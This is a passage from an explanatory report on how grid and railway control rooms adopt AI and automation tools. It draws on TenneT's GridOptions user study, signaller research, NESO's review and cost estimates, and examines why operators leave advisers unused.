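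The operator first sees a table comparing the plans by highest line loading and number of substations to change in each period. Further views show the flows after each possible failure and the exact switches to operate. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. On one example day, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in several hours. These are early results from the tool's own developers, who left a fuller analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

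In the first live version of the software, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans and calculated each day how those plans would perform. The software could produce new plans every day, but operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it, and 20 new ones every evening would have been too many. The full search for new plans also took too long. Developers ran it separately on past days and could update the list about once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators.

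The fixed list gives up some of the benefit of searching, because the best plan for an unusual day may not be on it, but operators get to know each plan and its side effects. Other companies could copy this arrangement cheaply. It would also make the tool easier to test, since engineers could study every plan in advance.

### What the GridOptions user study measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) ran their user study with TenneT's eight senior operators in the control room, one at a time.

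| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

Four operators completed all 11 guided steps without help. Two others asked questions only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential to support their work.

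The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done especially well on the guided steps, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the results. The third had done less well but gave similar ratings. A workload score of zero means only that a few tasks in a test session felt easy. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could change the results.

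The three operators rated the tool's integration lower than other aspects of its usability. They sometimes did not look at the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. This saves time with familiar plans, but an operator who does this could miss a change when TenneT updates the list. The display could highlight any plan that has changed since the operator last used it.

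The study included no wrong advice, and it did not measure how often operators use GridOptions in ordinary work or how much congestion they avoid with it. Operators still make every decision and carry out the switching, often by giving instructions over the telephone. TenneT's tool is therefore at the first of the three steps. There is good evidence that operators can use it, but much less evidence about the quality of their decisions.

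### Automation in railway control

British signallers have worked for decades with automatic route setting, an older form of automation that follows written rules and does not learn. It uses the timetable to request routes for trains, and the interlocking checks each request as it would check one from a person. The signaller watches the traffic and takes over when the software's choice does not suit the situation, for example after a delay.

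For *Development of Design Principles for Automated Systems in Transport Control* (2012), Nora Balfe and colleagues interviewed ten signallers about the automation they use. The signallers generally had a poor understanding of it and found it hard to predict, but most had found ways to work with it effectively. This shows that people can use a system they do not fully understand, although each of them has to discover its weaknesses through experience.

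In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation in a rail signalling simulator. Signallers either set every route themselves, sent trains along predefined paths, or let the software set routes from the timetable. As automation increased, signallers perceived less workload in both normal and disrupted conditions. Their performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level. But predefined paths provided much of the benefit, potentially at a lower cost, which is a reason to compare an ambitious AI system with a simpler tool before buying it.

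For *Understanding Is Key* (2018), the same three researchers observed experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each. Some intervened much more than others, even at very similar workstations. Trust in these centres depended most on the signallers' understanding of the automation, whereas laboratory studies usually find that it depends mostly on reliability. The observations can't prove that better understanding causes people to intervene less, since signallers who trust the software may also pay more attention to how it works.

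Deutsche Bahn has introduced AI software for dispatchers on some suburban railways, starting in Stuttgart. The software predicts how a disruption will spread and suggests changes, such as a different order of trains at a junction, and the dispatcher decides whether to use them. The company has publicised savings of several minutes for individual trains, but these figures are hard to interpret because speeding up one train may delay others. Better measures would be the total delay to passengers after similar disruptions with and without the software, and the share of suggestions that dispatchers accepted.

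### How far adoption has got

Grid companies have adopted tools like GridOptions more widely than its eight users might suggest, but usually in a limited form. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) reviews software that searches for better grid layouts. NESO and its partners interviewed nine transmission companies and six suppliers, and also used published information. They found that 13 companies had such software partly developed and in operation.

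Only a handful of the 13 companies were in the early stages of using machine learning, and most of the software relies on conventional optimisation. Companies mainly use the software to plan hours or days ahead, and in most cases a support team runs the calculations and passes the results to the operators. The review describes current tools as confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

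NESO also found that no product handles current limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Most tools deal with overloaded lines and use a simplified calculation that cannot represent voltage properly. Operators need another program to check how a plan affects voltage, and using it adds to the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

In North America, NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which draws on a survey of companies, states that operators should have the final input. TenneT's arrangement fits that position, but Swissgrid's autopilot would fit only if setting its limits and supervising it counted as the final input. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI that supports operators in real time.

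Operators' own views are less well documented. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (2026). The operators considered automation essential because a more volatile grid requires more active balancing. They were also concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools made them hesitant. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the answers do not suggest that operators oppose automation in principle.

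### Why operators leave tools unused

Published cases of AI in control rooms point to more ordinary obstacles at least as strongly as to a lack of explainability, though research often treats explainability as the main condition for acceptance.

Effort and tool overload are the cause with the broadest support. Swissgrid's operators found the adviser too time-consuming, the Nordic operators said they had been overloaded with tools in the past, and TenneT's developers limited the number of new plans for a similar reason. Better explanations will not help operators who have no time to open the adviser.

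NESO concludes that companies cannot use this kind of software off the shelf, because each has its own working practices. Most suppliers also have trouble connecting their product to the control system, so they build a separate model of the grid, which someone must keep consistent with the control system's model. Otherwise, an operator may see a proposal based on yesterday's limit for line 3 while the control system shows today's.

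NESO estimates that an existing commercial service for relieving overloaded lines costs £1 million to £5 million a year, and that full automation would cost £50 million to £100 million over several years. It based these estimates on similar technologies because little direct data exists. In comparable systems, implementation labour makes up about 70% of the total cost and licences only a small fraction, so a company that budgets mainly for the licence will run out of money before operators can use the tool.

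The potential savings are also large. Balancing the British transmission grid cost £2,506 million in 2023/24, and NESO estimates that combining two or three switching actions could save 1–3% of that:

£2,506 million × 1% to 3% = about £25 million to £75 million a year.

NESO's summary gives only the £75 million figure. The lower figure would still pay for a commercial service several times over, if the service achieved it. The review cites a North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs. It also mentions university studies with savings of up to 50%, but these require more simultaneous switching than an operator could carry out.

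Cost is therefore a more convincing reason for small companies to hold back than for large ones. For a large company, getting several departments to change their systems at the same time is often harder than covering the cost. NESO plans a first version by March 2028, with a dedicated support team, and further development until 2036.

Support staff are easy to overlook in a budget. Keeping one specialist available around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time people at 36 hours each, before holidays and training. Swissgrid used interns for a time, which suggests that operators could not take on the extra work. A tool that needs permanent support staff may still be worthwhile, but the company should subtract their cost from the savings. It also has to plan for nights when no support is available.

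**Management support.** Swissgrid's project sped up once managers paid attention and the departments agreed on a common goal. The project also introduced full automation in that phase, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. Managers can provide money, training time and permission to change procedures. But if they demand high usage, operators may follow advice they would otherwise have questioned.

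The evidence is mixed on whether operators need explainability to accept AI. NESO reports that, contrary to assumptions, operators are not apprehensive about AI if it helps them with their tasks. But NESO interviewed companies and suppliers, so this may partly reflect what managers believe about their operators. Steiner mentions open discussions and organisational changes at Swissgrid, but no new explanations. However, British signallers' trust depended most on their understanding, and TenneT kept its list of plans short because operators needed to understand each one.

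These findings are compatible if explanation and understanding differ. The signallers learned about their software through years of use, and TenneT's operators learned a fixed set of plans. Neither group needed a chart showing which inputs had influenced a model. Familiar options, consistent behaviour and visible consequences may give operators most of the understanding they need.

This comparison is limited because engineers can trace how both systems reach their results. Automatic route setting follows written rules. The published version of GridOptions uses search and simulation, and machine learning is only a possible way to speed it up. Operators might have more trouble with a neural network that proposed a different action every time, and explanations could then matter more. Explainability was rarely the first obstacle in these cases, but the tools companies have introduced so far are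 mostly the easier ones to understand.

A company can find out which obstacle matters most in its own control room by recording where each suitable case drops out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser could have helped in 100 cases last month:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The operator never opened the adviser | 70 |
| The operator opened it, but the result came too late | 6 |
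| The operator saw the result and rejected it | 4 |
| The operator used the result | 20 |

Better explanations of the results could directly affect only the 4 rejected cases, and some of those rejections were probably correct. Showing the results on the main grid display could affect up to 70 cases. The company should still ask operators why they did not open the adviser. Some may have been too busy, but others may have stopped looking after it gave them advice they could not understand.
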